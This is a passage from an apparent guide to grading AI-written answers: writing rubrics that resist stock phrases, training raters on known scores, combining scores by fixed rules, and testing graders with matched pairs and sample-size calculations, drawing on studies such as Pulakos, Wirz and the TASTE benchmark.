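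Sounding authoritative doesn't raise a critique's strength score either. A critique of an argument for dualism (the view that mind and matter are distinct) earns nothing for saying that most philosophers reject it. Two critiques that give the same reasons get the same strength score, even if one declares a claim wrong and the other suggests it may not hold. Raters who follow this rule can't reward the assertive tone that kept Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers from noticing errors. For clarity, a dense proof can score 1 because its meaning is exact, while a smooth but vague paragraph scores 0.5 or less.

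A text in the dataset illustrates the dimensions. Many philosophers hold that purely factual statements can't entail a moral one, a barrier known as the is/ought gap. The text contains a proposed counterexample: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first critique replies that the argument is valid but doesn't cross the gap, because its first premise already contains an "ought". This is short, confident and mistaken. The first premise only reports what someone believes, and a person who thinks morality is nonsense could accept it. Another critique opens in almost the same words but finds the "ought" in the second premise. To claim that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true is to claim, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Three raters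 scored both critiques:

| | "Ought" in the first premise | "Ought" in the second premise |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00 to 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

The mistaken critique is relevant, clear and free of padding, so a rater might give it full marks for those three qualities and zero for strength and correctness. Averaging the five scores would give it 0.60. The overall score instead starts from strength × centrality, so a critique that refutes nothing starts at zero, however clear it is. People who write rubrics have to decide which qualities an answer must have, and make sure that points for other qualities can't make up for a lack of them.

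A good rubric doesn't guarantee a good judgment. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, scored the mistaken critique on the same dimensions and gave it 0.9 for strength, 1.0 for correctness and 0.9 overall. Its reasoning treated as true the claim that the first premise contains a hidden "ought", and every later score followed from that. A person who finds the critique plausible and doesn't test it would fill in the form the same way.

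Raters may adjust the overall score for insight and writing, within limits set by the guidance. Bad writing can lower a score much more than good writing can raise it. For example, good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while unclear, rambling and error-filled writing might lower a perfect refutation from 1.0 to 0.5.

The rubric is more vulnerable to critics who make many objections in the hope that one succeeds. A critique with one correct argument and nine wrong ones usually gets the same strength × centrality as the correct argument alone. The wrong arguments lower correctness, and a rater can lower the overall score because of them, but the rules don't specify by how much.

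Cooper and colleagues didn't compare their raters with people who had no rubric, or add stock phrases to critiques to see whether the scores changed. Raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often recognise a language model's style. Model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote were almost always strong. Raters might therefore have given some chatbot prose low scores partly because they recognised the style, as well as because of the quality of the argument. The is/ought example avoids this problem because its two critiques have much the same style.

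### Where careful raters still disagree

Some disagreements between raters come from the rubric itself. One text in the dataset defends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. A critique points out that voters still have to think strategically. Four raters scored the critique's strength between 0.55 and 0.94. The boundary between strength and centrality is blurred, so a rater can treat the critique as a strong attack on a minor claim or as a weaker attack on a more important one. When the two scores are multiplied, the products range only from about 0.21 to 0.34, and the overall scores range from 0.27 to 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters only on the product, but they keep both dimensions on the form because the split helps raters think.

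Other disagreements remain whichever dimensions a rubric uses. In a test on 52 critiques, raters scored separately and then discussed their differences. Discussion reduced most of the large differences to 0.3 or less, but three stayed large. One was over a critique based on the comparison that people born without legs are no freer to walk than people whose government removed their legs at birth. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because raters disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. Another was over a critique of a proposal to relocate households to mix ethnic groups. The critique's objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because raters disagreed about whether someone who proposes forced relocation has already considered that objection.

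A third source of disagreement, which matters more for stock phrases, is that a knowledgeable rater may credit a vague critique with a good argument it only points towards. Cooper and colleagues often saw this with critiques by language models, which sometimes contained a correct point followed by text that showed no understanding of it. An expert who reads "there are important practical concerns" can think of several, so expertise may make a rater more generous to an empty sentence. The rubric therefore instructs raters to read both texts fairly literally. Cooper and colleagues also suggest choosing positions that take a detailed critique to refute, since raters can easily read a simple point into a vague text but seldom a sophisticated one.

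Scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 were hard to assign precisely. Raters who differed by less than 0.3 in that range sometimes couldn't give a reason, but there was usually a reason for the difference between 0.01 and 0.1. A grading team would probably lose little by replacing two-decimal scores with four or five levels, as long as it reserves the lowest level for answers that achieve nothing.

### Rewriting a criterion

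It is reasonable to want an AI answer to acknowledge uncertainty, because that tells users how far to rely on the advice. But "Acknowledges uncertainty" is very easy to satisfy as a one-point criterion. Suppose a café owner sells coffee at £3 a cup and asks whether cutting the price to £2.70 would bring in more revenue. To increase revenue, the café would have to sell at least 112 cups for every 100 it sells now, and nobody can know in advance whether it will.

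A stricter version of the criterion has four levels:

- **0:** The answer doesn't identify any uncertain claim. A caution that would fit any answer doesn't count.
- **1:** It identifies the claim that is uncertain.
- **2:** It also gives a reason for the doubt that applies to this case.
- **3:** It also explains what finding would change the conclusion.

Three invented answers score as follows under the two versions:

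| Answer | Original (out of 1) | Rewritten (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes. The lower price will attract enough new customers to raise your revenue. That said, results may vary, and every business is unique." | 1 | 0 |
| "Probably not. I'm unsure how many extra cups you would sell, because I don't know how many people pass your door without coming in." | 1 | 2 |
| "Probably not. You would need to sell over 11% more cups, and I doubt you would, because regulars seldom want a second one. If a two-week trial beats 11%, keep the new price." | 1 | 3 |

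The first answer makes one doubtful claim, that enough new customers will come, and presents it as certain. The hedge at the end isn't attached to any specific claim. A rater looking for an acknowledgement of uncertainty will find one and award the point. The original criterion can't separate the three answers, so training a model on it wouldn't reward the extra work in the third.

A longer stock phrase might satisfy the new version too. "I'm not certain of this estimate because every market is different, and new information could change the conclusion" appears to contain a claim, a reason and a condition. Raters can catch it by asking whether the sentence could appear unchanged in an answer to a different question. This one could appear in an answer about house prices or the sale of a used car, so it scores 0. The 11% threshold and the two-week trial are specific to the café and would not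 fit those answers. Retranslation leaves out this check, but the team can apply it to the anchors before any grading starts.

A detail can be specific and still false. If the third answer had put the threshold at 5%, it would have looked just as precise, so someone has to redo the division. An answer could also recommend the price cut, explain its doubts well enough to score 3 for uncertainty, and still be bad advice, so correctness needs its own dimension.

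A good answer to a question that involves no uncertainty contains no hedge. In the example of the shop that raises and then cuts its price, the wrong answer would earn a point under the original criterion for "always check for rounding", and the right answer would earn none. The rewritten criterion would also penalise the right answer. The team therefore has to mark the criterion as not applicable to such questions before anyone reads the answers.

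The new version also takes longer to apply, because the wording alone is no longer enough. A rater can spot "results may vary" in a second, but has to follow the third answer's reasoning to give it a 3. If a team pays raters for only a few seconds per answer, they will probably score the wording whatever rubric they use.

### What each design gives up

*Scoring with Rubrics*, a guide from medical education, compares two rubric formats. Its example is a test in which students examine an actor playing a patient and then write a note about the case. With an analytic rubric, or checklist, the rater gives points for particular items in the note. With a holistic rubric, the rater places the student's whole performance, or a broad aspect of it, at one of a few levels.

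A checklist makes the scoring traceable and leaves raters with fewer hard judgments, but some items fit almost any case. A student could hand in the same note for several patients and collect points each time for stock phrases, such as "normal vital signs" or a line about an unremarkable family history. To prevent this, the guide's checklist includes an instruction to give no score to a note that describes the wrong condition. Like the multiplication in Cooper and colleagues' rubric, this keeps the student from collecting the easy points without getting the main thing right.

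Checklists also divide what they measure into separate items. The guide acknowledges that a list of items found in a note is weak evidence of how well the student reasons. A student might record every relevant finding and never connect them to a diagnosis.

In the guide's holistic example, a rater judges whether a student gathered information with possible diagnoses in mind, and marks the performance as minimal, partial or complete. The rater can choose a level quickly and consider how the findings fit together. But the choice requires expertise, and two experts can reasonably place a borderline student at different levels. An overall level also leaves more room for a fluent style to influence the score. The rewritten uncertainty criterion is a compromise, because its levels describe a progression but each one depends on something a rater can point to in the text.

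Adding dimensions may not add information, because raters' separate scores may mostly move together, as they did at Prolific. Each dimension also takes time to score and gives an answer another way to earn points. If "clear", "friendly" and "well organised" each count as much as "correct", an answer with only style can get three quarters of the marks. But with too few dimensions, the team can't see why an answer failed, and raters have to weigh style against substance in their heads.

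General criteria save work because one rubric covers every question, but the rater has to know what a good answer to each question contains. Question-specific anchors supply some of that knowledge. Encouragingly, Maurer found that non-experts rated as well as experts with anchored scales. The USDS experience is less encouraging, because its HR specialists had the experts' criteria and still reached different verdicts. But they were judging whole résumés, and anchors tied to the answer to one question leave less to interpret.

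Specific anchors take more work to write, and they can penalise a good answer that nobody foresaw. Levashina and colleagues describe the same trade-off within a single anchor. A sample answer is easy to recognise but can't represent everything a good applicant might say, while a general description covers more but leaves the rater to decide whether an answer fits it. Long anchors cover more cases than short ones, but interviewers may refuse to use them. Levashina and colleagues expect long anchors, and an anchor at every point, to work better, but they offer both as propositions to be tested. For AI answers, it is practical to keep the levels general and attach a short note to each question. The note for the café question would give the 11% threshold and allow credit for other sound reasoning.

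The most general objection to rubrics is that the quality of an answer isn't the sum of its parts. An answer might meet every criterion and teach the reader nothing, or succeed in a way that no criterion covers. This matters in fiction, where a story can break every rule in a rubric and be better for it. It matters less for a question about revenue, where most of what makes an answer good can be put into words.

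Cooper and colleagues deal with the objection by keeping an overall score and giving raters a fixed starting point for it. This lets a rater reward an insight that the other dimensions miss, but it also lets a general impression influence the score again. A team can check for this by reviewing the answers whose overall scores differ most from their dimension scores. If those answers share a merit that the rubric ignores, the rubric needs another dimension. If they only sound better than the rest, the raters are rewarding polish, and the team should allow smaller adjustments to the score.

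## How to train raters and combine their scores

Two people can apply the same rubric differently. For example, two raters score the café answer that says, "I'm unsure how many extra cups you would sell, because I don't know how many people pass your door without coming in." One gives it 2 out of 3 for uncertainty because it states a doubt and the reason for it. The other gives it 3, reasoning that a count of passers-by would presumably change the conclusion. Both have read the rubric carefully, but they disagree about how much an answer has to spell out.

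A scoring session should begin with practice on answers whose scores the team already knows. After that, raters work alone, without knowing which model wrote an answer. They score one dimension at a time and quote the words that justify each score. They discuss only large disagreements and keep their original scores on file. A fixed rule then combines the dimension scores into an overall score. Psychologists have studied the practice stage for decades, though mostly with people who rate employees and job candidates.

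### Practising on examples with known scores

In frame-of-reference training, raters score examples and a trainer corrects them until they share one standard. *Trade-offs between assessor team size and assessor expertise in affecting rating accuracy* (Wirz, Melchers and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical session. The trainer defined each dimension and gave examples of behaviour at different levels. The raters sorted written incidents by dimension and level, then discussed their answers. Next they rated a job candidate on video, compared their ratings and got feedback from the trainer.

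In the data that Wirz and colleagues used, the known scores came from scripts. The candidates were actors, and the researchers had decided in advance how well each script should score, so the right score didn't depend on anyone's impression of the video. A grading team can do the same by planting a fault in a good answer, such as changing the café's threshold from 11% to 5%. If a trainer instead sets the scores by impression and happens to like stock phrases, the training will teach the raters to like them too.

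The practice set should also include matched pairs, in which two answers have the same content but only one contains a stock phrase. If a rater gives more points for usefulness to the version that opens with "There are several key factors to consider here", the trainer can point out that the content is identical and ask what the extra points were for.

Two meta-analyses provide good evidence that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed four kinds of rater training, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that review with more than four times as many studies. Roch and colleagues found that the gain depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Borman's differential accuracy was among the measures that improved most. For each dimension, researchers correlate a rater's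 scores with the known scores across all the people rated, then average the results across dimensions.

Because this measure is a correlation, a rater can do well on it while scoring every answer a point too high. That matters little if a team only wants to know which of two models gives better answers, but a team with a pass mark also has to check how harsh or lenient each rater is, for instance by comparing the rater's average on the practice set with the known average.

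### Why a warning about bias can fall short

It would be quicker to tell raters about stock phrases and ask them not to be taken in. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, tested a similar shortcut. She randomly assigned 108 people to four groups. One group learned about common rating errors, such as generosity and the halo effect. Another learned what each dimension meant and what behaviour earned each score. A third group had both kinds of training, and the fourth had none. Everyone then rated managers on video, and Pulakos compared their ratings with experts' scores:

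| Training | Average distance from expert scores | Correlation with expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| Warnings about errors | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| Shared standard | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 |

(Pulakos averaged the correlations on a transformed scale, and the table converts them back.) Training on a shared standard cut the average distance by 0.41 points, a very large effect at about twice the standard deviation among raters within a group. Warnings alone improved the correlation, but the small drop in distance could be due to chance. Training that combined warnings with the shared standard produced a worse correlation than training on the shared standard alone.

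Warnings can backfire because raters can obey them without looking more closely at the work. A rater can avoid a halo effect by giving different scores on different dimensions, and avoid generosity by lowering every score. Pulakos's warned raters did spread their scores more. But, as Gorman argues, such "errors" are a poor guide to accuracy. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) pooled 10 studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of these "errors" and measures of accuracy. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979) also found that training reduced halo without making ratings more accurate.

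The same could happen with stock phrases, though none of these experiments used them. A rater who has heard only that "nuanced" is a warning sign can mark down every answer that contains it, including the correct ones, and would still be scoring the wording. A worked example gives better guidance because it can show that "There are several key factors" should not lower the score of an answer that goes on to give four relevant factors, or raise the score of one that gives none.

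Teaching raters a shared standard may not make them more accurate. *Rater training* tested the separate parts of frame-of-reference training against a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice increased the gain. Explaining the standard made raters agree more but didn't make them more accurate than the control group.

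The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Both of Pulakos's training programmes had raters practise on the same two videos and then gave them feedback, one on how accurate their scores were and the other on which errors they had made. Her result may therefore owe more to correction against known scores than to the explanation that came first. A team short of time would do better to shorten the explanation before cutting any practice.

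Even good training may not improve ratings of every quality equally. In Pulakos's experiment, training on the shared standard made ratings significantly more accurate on three of the five dimensions, including how well a manager resolved a conflict, but not on establishing rapport or motivating the subordinate. If the same holds for AI answers, a team can expect training to improve ratings of correctness more than ratings of warmth, and may need more raters for warmth.

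### Scoring an answer alone

Before raters see the answers, someone should shuffle them and remove the models' names and anything else that identifies the models. Labels alone can change readers' choices, as they did with GPT-4's and Queneau's passages. Hiding the source also lets a team find out what reviewers think of machine-written work when they don't suspect it. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) entered two AI-written research proposals in a real selection round without telling the selectors. Nobody noticed, and the proposals came 37th and last out of 74. Two proposals are too few to establish how good AI-written proposals are, but the reviewers ranked these two on their content and style rather than on a label.

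Even with the name removed, raters may guess the source from the style. For their main study, Baig and colleagues had a model rewrite every proposal into the same short format, so that length and layout revealed little about the source. They also told raters to focus on the concepts instead of picking out text that sounded like a language model. That instruction has the same weaknesses as other warnings about bias, so the common format is probably more dependable.

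Each rater then copies out the words that support a score before giving it. In the café example, a rater who wants to award a point for uncertainty has to write down "results may vary, and every business is unique". Seeing the sentence alone on the form makes it obvious that it would fit any answer. If there is nothing to quote, the rater writes "none" and gives the lowest score. Another kind of training that Wirz and colleagues describe supports this step indirectly. It teaches raters to record what a candidate does before they evaluate it, and it makes ratings more accurate than no specific training does, though less accurate than frame-of-reference training does.

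Raters should finish one dimension for a whole batch of answers before starting the next. When they return to an answer to judge its tone, they will have read many others and may have forgotten how they scored its facts. This is unlikely to remove the halo effect entirely, because the answer makes much the same impression on a second reading. If correctness matters a great deal, the team can have it scored by separate raters who never score tone.

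Raters should not see each other's scores throughout this stage. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) cites Highhouse and Brooks's argument that employers can reduce noise in hiring by breaking judgments into parts, agreeing on standards in advance, and combining independent evaluations. Independence is the easiest of these to lose. If a second rater sees that the first gave an answer a 3 and also gives it a 3, the team can't tell whether the second rater judged the answer independently.

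### What discussion added in the TASTE study

Baig and colleagues, who did most of their work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, wanted to test how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They first needed human judgments that other experts would share. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote three proposals for each of 45 research problems, 135 in total. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety took part as judges, and four of them judged the proposals for each problem.

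The four researchers first worked alone. Each gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher), and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each prompt. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores and confidence.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took one researcher's preference between two proposals and compared it with the preferences of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. Random choices would agree half the time. For proposals that answered the same prompt, the results were as follows:

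| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline comparison is between 53% agreement for all scores before discussion and 68% for strong-confidence scores after it. It therefore combines two changes, adding discussion and dropping the less confident scores. With discussion alone, agreement went from 53% to 49%. Keeping only strong-confidence scores, without discussion, raised it to 59%.

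Discussion may have helped researchers recognize which of their judgments deserved confidence. Agreement rose among the judgments they were sure of and fell among the rest, while overall agreement barely changed. If this is right, a team that holds discussions but then uses every score benefits little from them.

This is uncertain because the sample is small. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its standard error would be about 6 percentage points even if the comparisons were independent, which they aren't because they share raters and proposals. The rise from 59% to 68% is only about one standard error of the difference, so the apparent benefit of discussion among confident raters could be chance. The 15-point rise from 53% is less likely to be chance, but it compares a selected group of judgments with all of them.

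Baig and colleagues also tested whether averaging scores would work as well as discussion. They averaged each confident researcher's original score with the partner's and found 57% agreement, slightly below the 59% for the researcher alone. They conclude that discussion adds information that wasn't in the separate scores. That conclusion is plausible but not firm, because the 57% is based on only 44 comparisons.

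As a third filter, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. Among strong-confidence scores after discussion, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% (15 of 18 comparisons). They had more data for proposals written for different prompts. Few researchers had rated both proposals in such a pair, so for each proposal they drew a score from someone in the opposing discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. For these proposals, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 64% to 79% after discussion, but only from 54% to 59% before it, so a wide gap was a much better sign of shared judgment after discussion.

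The final benchmark has 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Baig and colleagues cut it down from 166 pairs by limiting each proposal to ten appearances, because one had appeared in 40 pairs. The estimate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they dropped. A stricter check, limited to pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

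None of these figures shows how often experts agree about an ordinary proposal. Four researchers each compared three proposals for each of 45 prompts, and only 19 of the 540 possible pairwise preferences passed the filters for confidence and gap. Discarding the rest makes sense for a benchmark, where a doubtful label would mark a model's reasonable choice as wrong. A team that has to score every answer can't discard the close calls, so it should expect agreement nearer to the unfiltered figures.

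The schedule for labeling the whole set also called for about 90 hours of experts' time. Researchers had 90 minutes to score each group of five prompts alone and 60 minutes to discuss them. In a separate comparison of human-written and AI-written proposals, Baig and colleagues skipped the discussion and the confidence ratings. Each kind of proposal won about half the time, but they didn't take this as evidence of equal quality, because the raters' agreement with each other was also around 50%.

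### Correcting a misreading or spreading a taste

A discussion can make two people agree because one of them had missed a sentence, or because one of them is more persuasive. To find out what the researchers disagreed about, Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work | 23% |
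| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, and a short conversation can often settle these. Another 44% came from different expectations or priorities. In those cases, one researcher can persuade the other, but neither can settle the disagreement by pointing to a line in the proposal.

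In one example, a researcher favoured a proposal because it was a simple first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another. They agreed to disagree, but she then marked the two proposals as equal, though she still listed the one she had favoured first. The summary of their conversation gives no sign that she had misread anything.

Comparing each researcher with the *other* pair is a good safeguard against mistaking persuasion for accuracy. If one person only persuaded their partner, the two would agree more with each other, but they would have no reason to agree more with the other pair, who took no part in their discussion. Cooper and colleagues' discussions lacked this check, so their raters may have come to agree more by correcting mistakes or by giving in.

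The safeguard is incomplete. The same ten people discussed many prompts in pairs, so a persuasive researcher's views could have reached members of an opposing pair through another conversation. Agreement between pairs can rule out a purely personal taste, but both pairs might have relied on a taste that most of the field shares.

Filtering by confidence brings a different risk, because it gives the most confident raters the most influence. One researcher supplied 110 of the 166 labels before the limit on appearances and 38 of the 92 after it. On strong-confidence scores after discussion, that researcher's preferences matched the opposing pair's 62% of the time, compared with 75% for the other six researchers who gave such scores. Both figures rest on about 30 comparisons, but they are not evidence that the most confident rater was the most representative. A team that filters by confidence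 should also limit how many labels each rater can supply.

A few rules can make discussion more likely to correct mistakes than to spread preferences. The team decides in advance how far apart scores must be to trigger a discussion, say two levels on a four-level scale. Each rater starts by reading out the evidence quoted on the form, so that the group can spot a misreading before anyone defends a score. A rater may then change a score only if they write down what they had missed. For example, they may change it after noticing that the answer gets the threshold wrong, but not just because they accept a colleague's point about the tone.

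The team keeps the original scores on file beside the revised ones. Baig and colleagues needed the original scores to find that discussion alone did not raise agreement. The team can also use them to check whether one rater's partners keep changing their scores towards that rater's. Only the original scores can be used to estimate how reliable a single rater is, because raters who have talked no longer give independent opinions.

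### How many raters to use

Averaging several raters' scores cancels some of their individual errors. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all raters share and an error of the rater's own. If the shared part has variance T and the errors have variance E, the reliability of one rater is r = T / (T + E). Averaging k raters leaves T unchanged but divides E by k, provided the errors are independent and equally large. The reliability of the average is therefore T / (T + E/k), which we can rewrite as the Spearman–Brown formula:

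reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If a single rater's reliability is 0.40, the combined score of three raters has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and the combined score of five has a reliability of 2.0 / 2.6 = 0.77. Going from one rater to three adds 0.27, but going from three to five adds only 0.10. Reaching 0.80 takes six raters, and reaching 0.90 takes fourteen.

Training raters can cost less than hiring more of them. If practice raised the reliability of one rater from 0.40 to 0.55 (an invented figure), the average score of three trained raters would have a reliability of 0.79, slightly higher than that of five untrained ones. Wirz and colleagues compared the two approaches but measured accuracy, not reliability. They collected ratings from 383 psychology students and managers, none of whom had worked as assessors, and repeatedly drew teams of up to ten from them.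 Larger teams were more accurate in most conditions, but training had a stronger effect than team size. Adding people made up for a lack of training only among the psychology students. Untrained managers did not match trained ones at any team size, perhaps because they made some of the same mistakes.

Averaging scores can't remove a preference that all raters share. In the formula, T includes that preference along with the target quality. If every rater adds half a point for a confident opening, the average will be half a point too high, whether there are five raters or five hundred. Reliability will look excellent, but the shared preference will still limit validity.

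The formula also fails if raters influence each other. Their errors are then no longer independent, so averaging removes less error than the formula predicts. A score that five people settled on together may be little more reliable than one person's score. A team should therefore calculate reliability from the scores raters gave before any discussion.

### Leaving the overall score to a rule

Once the team has an average for each dimension, it still needs one overall score. It could ask each rater for an overall verdict or use mechanical combination, which means applying a rule fixed before anyone reads the answers. For the café question, the rule might give an answer zero if its advice is wrong, and otherwise double its score for usefulness and add its score for uncertainty.

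A fixed rule for combining scores settles some disagreements in advance. Baig and colleagues let each researcher decide the overall score, but advised averaging the scores for the idea and the approach unless one mattered more for the topic. Differences over how to weigh such qualities were the main cause of about a fifth of the disagreements in their discussions. With a rule, the team chooses the weights once and openly, so they don't depend on who reads which answer, though the rule doesn't show which weights are right.

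A rule also applies the same weights every time, which people find hard to do in their heads. Suppose a rater's dimension scores, combined with constant weights, would correlate 0.50 with a later measure of quality. The rater instead gives correctness more weight on some answers than on others, for no good reason, so the overall verdicts correlate only 0.80 with the constant-weight scores. If the departures from constant weights are random, the verdicts correlate 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 with the later measure. Inconsistent weighting alone reduces the validity by a fifth.

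Raters' overall verdicts may depart from their dimension scores systematically, which for stock phrases is a greater danger than random error. A rater who correctly scores an answer 0 for uncertainty can still find it professional and raise the overall verdict. Calculating the overall score by a rule that uses only the dimension scores prevents this. The rule can't help if the phrase has already raised the dimension scores, and if it gives tone too much weight, it will do so for every answer.

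Raters will sometimes be right to object to the overall score the rule produces, because an answer can have a merit or a fault that no dimension covers. The team can let them propose a different score, with a written reason, while still using the rule's score. After a few hundred answers, it can check a sample of these proposals against the facts or against users' later results. It should do this before letting raters overrule any scores, because they can do so for the wrong reason, as the graders in Ghana seem to have done with AI-written essays.

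## How to test whether a grading scheme rewards wording

Stock phrases may still sway the result after a team has written a rubric, trained its raters and fixed a rule for combining scores. The team can check this with matched pairs, which are two versions of the same answer that differ only in whether they include a stock phrase. Raters who judge only the content should pick the version with the phrase about half the time. The team should run the test both before and after it introduces the rubric, because a 52% preference for the phrase afterwards would be an improvement if the earlier figure was 60%, but not if it was already 52%.

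### Building the pairs

The easiest way to make a pair is to add a phrase to a finished answer. For example, the team could put "Great question! There are several key factors to consider here" in front of the correct answer about the shop's prices. This hardly changes the content. To rule out length as the cause, the team can write a third version that opens with a plain sentence that is also ten words long, such as "You asked about the item's price after the two changes." If raters still prefer the version with the stock phrase, length isn't the reason.

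Tone and technical vocabulary run through a whole answer, so changing either means rewriting all of it, and many researchers use a language model for this. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos too, whatever they had asked it to change. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then measure the effect of the typos along with the effect of the tone. They therefore have the model rewrite twice, first making a cautious answer confident and then making the confident version cautious again. They compare the two rewrites, and since neither has the original typos, typos don't affect the comparison.

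The method assumes that the model makes the same kinds of accidental changes in both directions and that those changes affect the score equally in both versions. The first assumption fails if the model drops claims whenever it tries to sound cautious, as the models in Hosking and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to vary length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and had people judge 100 pairs for each. Their sample pairs show how easily a rewrite can change content as well as wording. In one pair, the short answer lists three benefits of regular exercise (better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress), and the longer one adds that the exercise might be jogging for at least 30 minutes a day. A person may prefer the longer answer because they want to know how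 long to jog. Keeping content equal is nearly impossible when testing vagueness, because an answer becomes vague by leaving out specifics.

A second person therefore has to check every pair. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students checked 500 pairs in which a language model had changed an answer's length or sentiment. Three of them rated each pair on four dimensions, from 1 (the altered version is much worse) through 3 (equivalent) to 5 (much better). The researchers recorded the share of ratings at 1 or 2 as well as the average, which is sensible because the average can be 3 even when some versions got worse and others got better. A grading team should also discard pairs in which the altered version was rated better, since it may have gained content.

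A checker who rates the quality of each version can be swayed by the phrase being tested. The team can more safely ask the checker to list the claims, reasons and caveats in each version, and drop the pair if the lists differ.

### Running the test

Raters may behave differently if they know they are being tested, so the team should scatter the pairs through ordinary work and randomise which version appears on the left. Two answers that differ only in their first sentence will still look suspicious side by side. The team can instead compare each version with the same third answer, from another model, and show the two comparisons to different raters. The effect of the phrase is the difference between the two versions' win rates. If raters normally score answers one at a time, half of them can score one version and half the other.

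A team testing its own grading should include hasty votes in the main analysis, because they go into its training data like any others and may be the votes most affected by wording. Juzek and Ward excluded such votes. They estimated the minimum time needed to read a text as 225 milliseconds plus 25 milliseconds per character, and discarded any vote cast in less than 40% of that time. This makes sense for a study of whether people who read the texts prefer certain words, but a team checking its own grading needs to test the votes it actually uses.

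### How many judgments it takes

A small test will often miss a small preference. NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives the number of observations needed to tell a proportion p₁ from a fixed value p₀, which here is 0.5. If the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real preference, the number is

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

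For a 55% preference, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40. Dividing by 0.05 gives 28, and squaring that gives about 780.

| True preference for the phrase | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 52.4% | about 3,400 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |

Halving the gap between the preference rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. With 1,700 judgments instead of 3,400, the team would detect a 52.4% preference only about half the time.

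*Judging the Judges* (2026) included a human test that was too small to reliably detect a modest preference for formatting. Two people chose between formatted and plain versions of 30 answers, 60 judgments in all, to find out whether AI graders' preference for formatting was a bias or a sign that formatting makes text easier to read. The two people agreed on 53% of the pairs, and the researchers concluded that the choice is ambiguous for human readers. But the margin of error on the human preference was about 13 percentage points, and a test of that size would miss a 60% preference about two times in three. The researchers also define bias as a systematic preference that human readers don't share, so their definition can't be used to test human graders for bias.

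### Why twenty votes from one person are not twenty votes

The numbers in the table assume that each judgment is independent. Suppose one rater hates "Great question!" and votes against it every time. Her first vote is informative, but the next nineteen reveal little about how anyone else would vote. If each rater gives m votes, and two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, then n votes are worth only

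n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 votes per rater and a correlation of 0.05 (an assumed figure), the divisor is 1.95. Detecting a 55% preference would then take about 1,520 votes, from 76 people.

Votes on the same pair are also correlated, because a phrase may suit one answer better than another. In Juzek and Ward's experiment on overused words, the preference had a variance of 0.006 between pairs, while a single vote has a variance of about 0.25, so two votes on the same pair had a correlation of about 0.024. Each pair received about 135 votes, so the total number of votes has to be divided by 1 + 134 × 0.024 = 4.2. Their 4,039 votes were therefore equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. Recruiting more people would have helped little, because with 30 pairs the differences between pairs alone leave a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. They would have learned more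 from several hundred pairs with a few votes on each.

When people and pairs both vary, the two corrections roughly add. Suppose 100 raters each judge 20 of 200 pairs, so every pair gets 10 votes. With the correlations above, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 + 9 × 0.024 = 2.2, and the 2,000 votes count as about 920 independent ones, enough to detect a 55% preference. If ten raters instead judge all 200 pairs, their 2,000 votes count as only about 180. If those ten will do all the team's grading, though, the team may only want to know how they vote, and then differences between them and other raters don't matter.

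### Estimating the preference

A mixed model makes these corrections from the data, without assumed correlations. For votes, the simplest version is

log-odds of choosing the phrase = μ + rater effect + pair effect.

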